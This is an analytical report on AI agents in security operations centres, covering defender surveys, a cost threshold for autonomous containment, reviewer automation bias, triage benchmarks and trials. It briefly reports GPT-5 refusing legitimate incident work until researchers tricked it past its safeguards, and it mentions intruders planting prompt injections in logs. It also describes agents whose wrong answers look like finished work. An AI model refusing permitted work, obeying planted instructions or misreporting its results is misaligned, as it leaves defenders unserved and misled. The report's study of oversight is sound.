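Trust also varies by task. Bromiley asked respondents which tasks they were confident AI could decide without a person. Classifying threats was the most common answer, at 49%, while 37% chose sorting alerts and only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, which is the decision that matters most before anyone disconnects a machine.

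Far more defenders approve of agents in principle than are ready to use them. Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of 100 security executives and directors, found that 84% agreed agents should do tier 1 work, but only 22% were ready to automate even its basic tasks. The sample is small, and the vendor wants to sell to hesitant buyers. Still, the result is consistent with the other surveys, and together they are much better evidence of caution than Flashpoint's adoption figures. Defenders seem willing to use AI, but not to let it take serious action alone.

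### Changes from year to year

SANS repeats some of its survey questions every year, and in Bromiley's survey, active use of AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, while the share with no plans for it fell from 9% to 4%. Everyone in the 2026 sample worked for an organisation that was already using or planning to use AI of some kind, so 78% is probably too high for security teams in general. The rise is large enough that it is likely real, though differences between the samples may account for some of it.

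Threat intelligence teams have adopted AI more slowly. SANS (2025) found that just over a third of organisations used AI in this work, compared with 45% a year later.

The share of Bromiley's respondents who reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. More teams were using AI in 2026, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the tools got worse. If both figures cover all respondents, and only users of AI could report a shortcoming, the rate among users would have fallen from 90% to 81%. The main obstacle in 2025 was connecting AI to existing systems, but in 2026 the most common answer, at 40%, was trust and transparency in AI's decisions.

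Agents have a much shorter record than AI in general. The Hacker News reports that SOC-CMM's survey found the use of agents grew by 118% in a year, but it doesn't give the starting level, so use could have risen from 5% to 11% or from 30% to 65%.

### What respondents cannot know

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether the agents work, because many teams don't measure it. Only 25% of Bromiley's respondents track recall, the share of real attacks that the AI catches, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate. The most common measure, tracked by 45%, is time and cost saved. A team could honestly report being pleased with an agent that saves hours every day but misses one attack in five.

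Reports of errors are just as hard to interpret. ISC2 found that 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation, but a single bad recommendation was enough to count. Bromiley asked for a number, and 9% said AI had misled their team more than 20 times in a year. Twenty bad recommendations would be about one in 1,800 for a SOC that handles 100 alerts a day, a lower error rate than many human analysts have, but more than one in three for a team that consulted the tool once a week. Neither survey recorded how often people made the same mistakes.

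The reasons people give for their caution may not be the real ones either. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind that output, so at least 63% said both. Perhaps they can follow the reasoning in routine cases but want more explanation before an agent disables an account. Or they may cite a lack of explanation because that is easier than admitting that nobody has had time to test the tool.

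Blame is another possible reason. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an action recommended by AI goes wrong. Such an analyst has good cause to insist on approving each action, even if the agent is right more often than the analyst. Changing who is accountable for mistakes might remove that incentive, but better explanations wouldn't.

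## When it pays to let an agent act without approval

Human approval catches some of an agent's mistakes, but it also gives an attacker more time. One of Flashpoint's respondents, whom Palmer quotes, thought a confidently wrong agent was worse than a slow one. Whether that is true depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how much damage an attacker can do during the delay. A simple calculation suggests the respondent is right about some actions and wrong about others. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to use its own.

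### Why most flagged alerts are harmless

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day and 10 of them are real attacks. The base rate, the share of alerts that are real before anyone sorts them, is 0.1%. An agent that catches 95% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts will flag, on average, 9.5 real attacks and about 100 harmless alerts. Its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real, is only about 9%.

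With b for the base rate, s for the share of real attacks the agent catches and f for the share of harmless alerts it wrongly flags, the formula is:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 999 to one, so reducing false flags improves precision far more than catching more attacks does. Reducing the false flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%, while catching all 10 attacks would leave it at 9%.

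In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) worked this out for software that watches networks for intruders. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even software that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected people to stop caring when one went off. The 9% example is not especially pessimistic. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%.

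An agent can improve on its first guess by investigating further. Suppose it finds something 20 times as common in real attacks as in false alarms, perhaps the forwarding rule in the accountant's mailbox. The chance of a real attack then rises from about 1 in 11.5 to about 2 in 3. The 9% is an average over everything the agent flags, and the probability for a single alert can be much higher or lower.

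### The threshold for acting at once

Let p be the probability that an attack is real, L the loss avoided by acting now instead of after review, and C the cost of acting wrongly. If the agent acts at once, the organisation saves L with probability p and pays C with probability 1 − p. Acting at once pays when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

This assumes that a reviewer would eventually decide correctly, so waiting has no downside when the alert is harmless. The last column of the table applies the rule to the agent described above, for which about 9% of flagged alerts are real.

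| Action | C | L | Threshold for p | Average result of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an address | $200 | $20,000 | 1% | Gain of about $1,550 |
| Disconnecting a server | $20,000 | $180,000 | 10% | Loss of about $2,600 |
| Shutting down a production database | $500,000 | $100,000 | 83% | Loss of about $448,000 |

The agent should block addresses without approval. More than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes, but one timely block prevents as much harm as 100 wrong ones cause, so a slower agent would be worse, even if the fast one is annoying. On its usual evidence, the agent should need approval to disconnect a server, because it narrowly misses the threshold for acting alone. The extra evidence that raised p to two thirds would take it well past that threshold. Even that evidence would not justify letting it shut down the database, because the shutdown does far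 more harm than the attacker could do while an analyst looks at the case.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If an analyst can review a proposal within minutes, L for the server might fall to $20,000, which would raise the threshold to 50%. At night, with nobody on duty, the threshold might be well below 10%. A wrong block also costs more if the address belongs to the organisation's payment processor. If C were $50,000, the threshold for blocking that address would be 71%. A sensible team would give the agent a list of addresses it may never block, and make its other blocks expire after about an hour.

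Practitioners disagree about these risks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers who had used language models. One analyst argued that delay is riskier than a wrong decision, since an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another thought automated responses were too risky, and both could be right about their own employers.

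The word "confidently" in the respondent's complaint matters because the team needs a source for p. If it uses the agent's stated confidence, an agent that reports 95% for alerts that are real 9% of the time will pass all three thresholds and shut down the database. The team's record of how often similar proposals were right is a better guide, but it takes a long time to build for drastic actions. Under the Wilson method used earlier for Flashpoint's sample, an agent would have to be right on all of 20 proposed shutdowns before the bottom of the 95% range, at 84%, passed the threshold. One mistake in 20 would lower it to 76%, and few organisations will ever see 20 attacks on one database.

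The formula also relies on averages. A firm that could be ruined by one wrong shutdown may reasonably want more certainty than the formula requires.

An agent can wait briefly before responding instead of acting at once or waiting for a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an earlier analysis of the same dilemma, notes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes detection useless. It proposes policies based on how long to wait before responding. If an agent waited two minutes, it could check three more logs and would incur a small part of L.

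### Closing alerts

Closing an alert needs a separate calculation because the possible mistake is ignoring a real attack. Let q be the probability that an alert the agent would close reflects a real attack, M the loss if that attack goes unnoticed, and R the cost of having an analyst check. Letting the agent close the alert pays when q is below R/M. If a check costs $20 and a missed attack costs $200,000, q must be below one in 10,000.

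The agent in the example leaves about 9,890 alerts unflagged, with an average of 0.5 real attacks among them, or about one in 20,000. Checking all of these alerts by hand would cost about $198,000 a day, while the missed attacks would cost an average of $100,000, so the agent may close the alerts without approval. An agent that caught only 80% of attacks would leave two real ones unflagged, or about one in 5,000 alerts. Those missed attacks would cost an average of $400,000, which is more than the cost of checking by hand, so that agent should not close alerts alone.

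These two agents would be hard to tell apart by their results, because at least 99.97% of the alerts that either one closes are harmless. When attacks are this rare, even a poor detector is nearly always right when it raises no alarm, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time.

Complaints wouldn't reveal the difference either, since people don't call the help desk about a wrongly closed alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five agent designs on alerts from a recorded attack and found that the agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert. When searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. An empty result may only mean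 that the agent searched the wrong log. The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it to a person, although closing ends the investigation.

Tsegai and colleagues built a remedy that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and has a separate agent challenge each proposed decision. It missed 3% of attack alerts, compared with 40% for the best of the five earlier designs. The analysts' queue grew, however, because 18% of all alerts reached them, compared with 14% or less before.

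Reopening a random sample of closed alerts is a poor way to measure q when attacks are rare. If the weaker agent closed its 9,890 or so alerts and an analyst reopened 500 of them every day, a missed attack would turn up in the sample about one day in ten, and the analyst would still have to recognise it. Staging attacks is much more efficient. Out of 100 staged attacks, the first agent would miss about five and the weaker one about 20. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC and scoring how well analysts identify and investigate them. The same method could test an agent, provided the staged attacks resemble real ones.

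### What a human reviewer adds

The threshold assumed a reviewer who always decides correctly. Real reviewers are subject to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

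Automation bias can undermine human approval in two ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. In a SOC, an analyst would make the first kind of error by approving a needless disconnection and the second by not reopening a wrongly closed alert.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts than among the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker evidence or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the US military academy at West Point had about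 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy task.

SOC analysts are experts too, but they are often overloaded. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are already busy. The effect of time pressure alone is less certain, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites studies with conflicting results. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks they assessed, and a few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One SOC manager described how a team skips a review because the tool has been working well, then skips it "again and again".

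A lax reviewer lowers the threshold. If h is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, approval prevents only hC of harm for each wrong proposal, and the threshold becomes hC / (hC + L). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests how low h can be. When prompted for approval, one group of people approved 40% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task, and another group approved 67%. If a SOC's reviewers did as well as the first group, h would be 60%, and the threshold for disconnecting a server would fall from 10% to about 6%, so the agent's 9% would now exceed it.

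That is a reason to try improving the review before abandoning it, because the organisation still pays for every wrong disconnection. For the database, even this reviewer is worth having, because rejecting 60% of the wrong shutdowns would save about $274,000 per proposal on average, while the delay would cost less than $9,000.

Part of the improvement can come from asking for approval less often. At ten minutes each, 109 proposals take 18 hours to review. If 90 of them are address blocks that the agent may make alone, the other 19 take about three hours, and the analyst has time to read them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar view from Microsoft, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. It also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue, the habit of confirming prompts without reading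 them, as a core vulnerability. All three companies sell AI agents and would like them to interrupt customers less, but the experiments on approval give their argument some support.

Other measures improve each review. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Requiring this would suit a database shutdown, but for routine alerts it would use up most of the time saved. Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check but can otherwise increase over-reliance, which is a reason to show analysts the raw search results rather than a persuasive summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among an agent's proposals to see whether reviewers still catch them.

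### Human analysts also miss attacks

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that people do this work badly too. *Cry Wolf* cites research showing that human operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, as they are in most SOCs. Axelsson drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, and thought most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

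Many alerts would never get a careful look from anyone. At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take more than 100 analysts a full eight-hour shift. If an alert would otherwise sit unread in a queue, even the agent that catches 80% of attacks is a large improvement. The earlier limit on q applies only where an analyst would have checked the alert, and the fair comparison is with the SOC as it currently runs.

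However, an agent may repeat its mistakes more than a person would. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. An analyst would probably learn to recognise the backups after one or two nights. An agent with the power to disconnect machines could interrupt them every night until somebody corrected it, so C should include the harm from repeated errors. Limiting how many machines an agent may disconnect before a person checks would prevent much of that harm.

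### What government agencies advise

In 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published guidance on automated playbooks. They said automated response can match the speed of attackers who use automation themselves, but warned that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. They considered automated response platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team or an established SIEM. An inexperienced team would also struggle to estimate p.

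The advice on agents is stricter. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as the Australian Cyber Security Centre published it, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to give them more autonomy in stages. A person should approve actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Operators or designers, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

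Much of this agrees with the threshold. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and impact and reversibility largely determine C. Blocking an ordinary address for an hour could count as low-risk, unlike shutting down a production database. The agencies also insist that operators set the limits, which guards against an agent that overrates its own judgement.

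They give little weight to L, the cost of delay. If L were zero, the threshold would be 100% and no agent would ever act alone. Treating L as zero is a reasonable approximation for many of the agents the guidance is meant for, which approve purchases or answer customers, but a poor one for an agent facing an intruder. More specific advice for defenders may come from NIST, the American standards agency, whose draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 has AI-enabled defence as one of three focus areas. In May 2026, NIST was still weighing how the profile should cover agents (NIST, 2026).

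The difference matters most for actions like disconnecting a server. The six agencies want agents to stop and hand over to a person when a situation is uncertain. A purchasing agent can do that safely, but if an intruder is copying files at night and the on-call analyst takes an hour to answer, stopping gives the intruder another hour to copy them. A SOC that follows the advice therefore needs someone awake to take over, or must decide in advance which machines the agent may disconnect until morning.

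## How well agents do defensive work in controlled tests

The error rates in the calculations above were illustrative. Researchers measure real ones with benchmarks, which give agents prepared cases with known answers, and with trials, which compare analysts who have AI with analysts who don't. The strongest models in the benchmarks below came out in November 2025. Scores had been rising quickly from one model to the next, so agents in late 2026 would probably do better.

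### Threat intelligence tasks

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) tested language models on the kind of work that Flashpoint's respondents do. It combined four earlier benchmarks with material from real threat databases. The tasks covered putting an observation in context, identifying the attacker, predicting what comes next and recommending a response. General models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, did better on most tasks than models trained specifically for security.

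GPT-5 linked activity to the right attacker 89% of the time, compared with 65% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5 matched threats to the right software flaw only 65% of the time. Its written work seems much worse, as its detection rules scored 0.38 out of 1. That score is hard to interpret because the scoring method, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. A rule that works can score low if it is worded differently.

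Meng and colleagues sorted the failures into three classes. One is spurious correlation, in which the model treats things that appear together as connected. For example, Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many flaws in the same product. When a threat report cited one of those flaws, GPT-5 wrongly concluded that attackers had exploited all of them in the same campaign.

Contradictory knowledge means that the sources disagree and the model mishandles the disagreement. After attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories said the patches solved the problem, while others warned that the intruders' backdoors survived patching. A system using the model Qwen wrongly concluded that patching was enough.

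Constrained generalisation means that a model fails on threats unlike those in its training data. For the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file transfer product, a model predicted ordinary ransomware with a single victim and missed the harm to other organisations down the supply chain, such as the BBC.

Among the cases that people labelled, 23% involved an unfamiliar threat, 22% involved conflicting reports and 16% involved an irrelevant factor, such as geography, that the model mistook for a cause. A case can involve more than one of these. For the full dataset, a panel of four language models did most of the labelling and people checked fewer than 2% of cases, but the percentages were close to those from the cases people labelled.

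Many of these failures are fixable. When the researchers filtered the source material by date and reliability and told the models to check their evidence before answering, errors from outdated information fell from 17.5% to 2.6% in general models. Failures on unfamiliar threats were harder to fix, remaining in 8% of cases for general models and 11% for the security models. Instructing the models to state what information they lacked helped more in these cases than supplying newer reports.

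### One alert from evidence to score

To build a benchmark for alert triage, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs containing a staged attack through a working SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a SOC. The logs' creators had marked which events belonged to the attack, so the researchers knew the right answer for every alert. Their sample had 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones.

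The agent starts with a single alert, such as a user logging in to her mail from an address inside the company, and no other evidence. It can search for related alerts, follow a user or address through the logs, count how often something happened and look for unusual spikes. When it has enough evidence, it escalates or dismisses the alert and explains why. Software then compares the decision with the hidden answer. From all 1,247 decisions, the researchers calculate the share of attack alerts that the agent escalated, the share of its escalations that were real attacks, and the share of all alerts that an analyst would still have to read.

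All five of the standard designs tested ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, which could make only three searches, did best. Having the agent review its own verdict made it less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong answers but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but made 132 right answers wrong.

The researchers' own design, described earlier, cut the share of missed attacks from 40% to 3% with the same GPT-4.1, so the model was not the reason for the 40% miss rate. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, did equally well in the new design, while the older Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of attacks. Knowing which model a product uses is therefore not enough to judge how well it will detect attacks. The new design took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for a SOC with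 10,000 daily alerts.

This test was easier than it looks, partly because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A crude playbook that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. That is slightly better than the new agent, which caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms. Nobody could safely have written that playbook in advance, since web errors on a live network are often harmless. Still, the agent mostly had to recognise one noisy kind of activity, an intruder probing a web server, and it caught one of the five attack alerts from other activity.

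Five alerts are too few to estimate a failure rate. The agent did better on a second recording, in which the attack went on to password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in that recording and raised two false alarms.

### Whole incidents

After triage, analysts have to reconstruct what an intruder did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this task using 25 incidents from websites where junior analysts train. The agent gets security tools and evidence, such as captured network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory. It then has to answer a list of questions, like which address scanned the network or how the attacker stole passwords.

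*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on logs from eight attacks staged on a fictional company, collected in 57 database tables. For each question, the agent starts from one alert and has to write database queries to find a detail several links away. A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last step before the solution, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. The average score is therefore higher than the share of questions answered correctly.

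| Model | Released | Average share of questions right (Jajodia and colleagues) | Incidents with every question right | Average score out of 1 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 58% | 3 of 25 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 41% | 1 of 25 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81% | 5 of 25 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 82% | 8 of 25 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.58 |
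| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 |

The best score on Wu and colleagues' test roughly doubled in the 18 months or so between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Agents have had another year of progress since then, so the 0.61 score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

The score of eight incidents out of 25 reflects a strict standard, since a model must answer every question about an incident correctly. Incidents have about nine questions on average, so a model that answers 80% of questions correctly overall will usually get at least one wrong per incident. An analyst could still use its correct answers. The models were best at detecting scans and worst at analyzing a computer's memory, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered a third of the questions on the hardest incident.

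Solutions to these training exercises are on the internet, so a model may have memorised them. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions, renamed the files and tried exercises published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 got 17 of 20 questions right on the newer exercises, so memory probably doesn't explain its score. GPT-5 also refused some of the work as a violation of its usage rules, and the researchers had to trick it into continuing. A security team might meet the same refusals during an incident.

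Other tests cover less of the job. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about either a threat intelligence report or a report on what a malicious program did when run in isolation. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), a model gets full marks only if it picks every correct option and no others. The model is given the evidence, so the test measures how well it reads evidence but not how well it finds it.

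Some tests are too small to show much. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, the triage prototype was right on all six alerts, while the rule-based baseline caught 75% of the attacks, a difference of one alert.

### Analysts with and without AI

Most SOCs keep a person in charge, so how analysts perform with an agent matters at least as much as how the agent performs alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product on emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Each of the 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails, and the fastest and most accurate earned up to $85. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an agent had arranged them.

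Bono estimates that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they skipped the emails it had cleared. Skipping those emails accounts for about 83% of the gain. The analysts actually read all 25 emails in the trial, and Bono calculated the effect of skipping afterwards. The estimate also assumes a perfect agent, because the agent made no mistakes on the real emails. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, and with one email in five malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times, which is still large.

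Bono planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to see how analysts handled them. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts' verdicts repeated the mistake, while the group without AI missed 17% of the same kind of email. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 48% without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. So the analysts checked the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, but were less careful when it called one harmless.

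Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent clears. Those reviews are probably a poor use of their time, but analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks. They would have caught none if the agent had closed the emails. A SOC could instead have analysts check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict. The group without AI caught 83% under roughly those conditions.

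The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a trial of Dropzone AI's agent. In July and August 2025, 148 people with varying SOC experience were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent. Each investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins. According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, the file-access alert took 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it, and the failed-login alert took 30 minutes with it and 78 without.

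The accuracy figures are less reliable because the published accounts disagree. Dropzone AI reports an improvement from 68% to 97% on the first alert and from 63% to 85% on the second, or 29 and 22 percentage points. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) gives the same two gains in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports increases from 86% to 97% and from 81% to 85%, or 11 and 4 points. In all three accounts the agent improved accuracy, but the improvement could be modest or very large.

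Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study, while the alliance describes the company as a member that supported the project without influencing its content. The choice of alerts is a more serious limitation. The study covered investigations in which a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so it can't show whether the agent helps analysts recognise harmless activity, which makes up most of a SOC's work.

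Before these trials, Microsoft had tested its chat assistant, Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, last updated in March 2024, Edelman, Bono and colleagues had people summarise incidents, analyse scripts and write reports. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* reports gains of 7% in accuracy and 22% in speed from the company's early trials. The later trials of agents found much larger gains, but they used different tasks, and the assistant is now an older generation of the technology.

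### Do the tests measure confidence?

None of the results above show whether the agents are well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 95% of the time when they report 95% confidence. That information would matter to a defender who fears a confidently wrong agent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes the confidence scores of current detection systems as usually miscalibrated and unrelated to how much harm a wrong decision would do.

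Jajodia and colleagues count "confident but incorrect" answers, which made up 15% of GPT-5's responses and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The label means only that the model submitted a wrong answer instead of giving up or running out of turns, so it doesn't measure how sure the model was. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 almost never gave up, so wrong answers were 77% of its failures, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would see far fewer failures, but a larger share of them would look like finished work.

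The agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed states its confidence. In one case, when a user's account logged in to her mail seven times in three minutes, the agent proposed treating this as an attack and gave its confidence as 0.95. A second agent, which saw the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, objected that there had been no failed logins and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third agent agreed with the second and correctly closed the alert.

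This review overturned 31 proposals, correctly each time. All 31 alerts were false alarms, so the review never caught an attack that the first agent wanted to dismiss. The system still got 19 alerts wrong, and on each the second agent rated the strength of its objection at 0.2 or less out of 1. An analyst who checked only the alerts where the agents disagreed would have found none of these mistakes.

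Meng and colleagues change details that shouldn't affect a model's answer, such as a report's date or the victim's industry, and treat the answer as unreliable if it changes. They use this check instead of asking the model how sure it is. Combining the answers from the altered versions raised GPT-5's score for detecting false flags, which are clues planted to incriminate someone else, from 0.68 to 0.77. A SOC could run the same check on an agent's more drastic proposals, though this would take several extra runs.

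People are not obviously better calibrated than agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's trial, analysts working without AI were less accurate than those using it but about as confident, and both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review takes the similar ratings as a sign that the agent didn't create false assurance.

### How live work differs

Attacks are far more common in these tests than in a SOC. They made up 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main test, half of the larger alert set that Jajodia and colleagues used, and 20% of the emails in Bono's queues. About 95% of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' agent escalated were real attacks. With the same error rates but one attack in 1,000 alerts, the base rate given earlier, that share would fall to about 8%.

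Small tests also can't establish the very low false alarm rates that a SOC needs. GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly in Jajodia and colleagues' larger set and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts across their two sets. With only 80 harmless alerts, the true false alarm rate could still be up to 4.6% by the Wilson method, or about 460 false alarms in a day of 10,000 alerts. Harmless alerts in a benchmark are also less varied than those in a SOC. Three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main test.

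Agents in tests also lack local knowledge. Whether the accountant's login from Brazil is an attack depends on where she is, and an agent in a benchmark can't check travel records or phone anyone. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting agents to information about planned maintenance, approved changes and what each account is for. Agents might do better at a company that did this than they do in benchmarks, but they might do worse at a company with poor records.

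The attackers in a recording cannot react to the agent. Wu and colleagues modelled their eight attacks on known ones, including a 2021 ransomware campaign. Jajodia and colleagues assume that all the evidence is intact, but a real intruder may delete logs, and would have good reason to if they knew that many agents dismiss an alert when their searches find nothing. Such an intruder might also plant instructions for the agent in the logs, a technique called prompt injection.

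Finally, a wrong decision in these tests has no consequences. Accuracy scores usually count a missed attack and a needless escalation as equally bad. Bono's payment scheme was more realistic, giving four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, but that is still far from the earlier example, where a missed attack cost 10,000 times as much as a check. None of the agents could block an address or disconnect a machine, so the results are much better evidence for letting agents investigate and rank alerts than for letting them contain attacks. A test of containment would need a copy of a working network, where disconnecting the wrong server also brings down the services that depend on it.

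## What records from working deployments show

Agents in daily use face the real mix of alerts, so their records could show what benchmarks can't. Few such records are public, and most come from companies that sell the product. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared organisations that used Microsoft's chat assistant, Copilot, with similar ones that didn't. Microsoft's *St. Luke’s saves nearly 200 hours monthly with AI-powered Security Copilot agents* (2025) is a customer story about an American hospital network. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, analysed alerts from customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. Palo Alto Networks built and uses the threat intelligence agent mentioned earlier.

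| Users | Task | What the AI may do | Reported result | Compared with | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 organisations with Copilot, 2024 | Summarising incidents and suggesting responses | Advise only | Incidents resolved 30% faster from the third month | 88 similar organisations | Bono and colleagues, who worked for Microsoft |
| St. Luke's, 2025 | Sorting emails that staff report as suspicious | Close emails it judges harmless | Nearly 200 hours saved a month | Not stated | Hospital staff, through Microsoft |
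| Intezer's customers, 2026 | Triage of alerts that AI tools set off | Close, flag or escalate alerts | 81.7% closed automatically, 5.4% escalated | No comparison | Fishbein |
| Palo Alto Networks' researchers, 2026 | Collecting threat intelligence | Write and send internal reports | No figures | Hours of manual reading | Palo Alto Networks |

None of these accounts gives the number of attacks the AI missed, and none covers an agent that contains attacks.

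### Why faster responses are hard to interpret

Bono and colleagues used Microsoft's records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. They matched each organisation that adopted Copilot with a similar one that hadn't, based on industry, country and the Microsoft security products it paid for. They measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when somebody marked it resolved, and compared how that time changed in the two groups. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a wave of phishing, cancels out.

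In the first month after adoption, Copilot users were about 3% slower than the comparison group. In the second month they were 13% faster. Both differences could easily be due to chance. From the third month they were 30% faster, but the standard error implies a 95% range from less than 1% to about 51%. Microsoft advertises the result on its *Security Copilot* page as a 30% reduction for customers, which leaves out the first two months.

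Copilot may not have caused the improvement. Bono and colleagues point out that a SOC might buy it because its budget has grown, and the larger budget could also pay for more analysts, other software or training. The organisations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy it, so the figure probably overstates the improvement others would see.

Average times can also fall because the cases get easier. Suppose a SOC handles 80 harmless alerts a day at five minutes each and 20 serious ones at an hour each, for an average of 16 minutes. If a noisy new rule adds 100 harmless alerts a day, the average drops by 34% to 10.5 minutes, although nobody is working faster and the team has more to do. Bono and colleagues adjusted for each incident's severity, the number of alerts in it and the products that raised them, which partly corrects for this. They also left out incidents that took more than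 12 hours, but raising that limit to two days barely changed the estimate.

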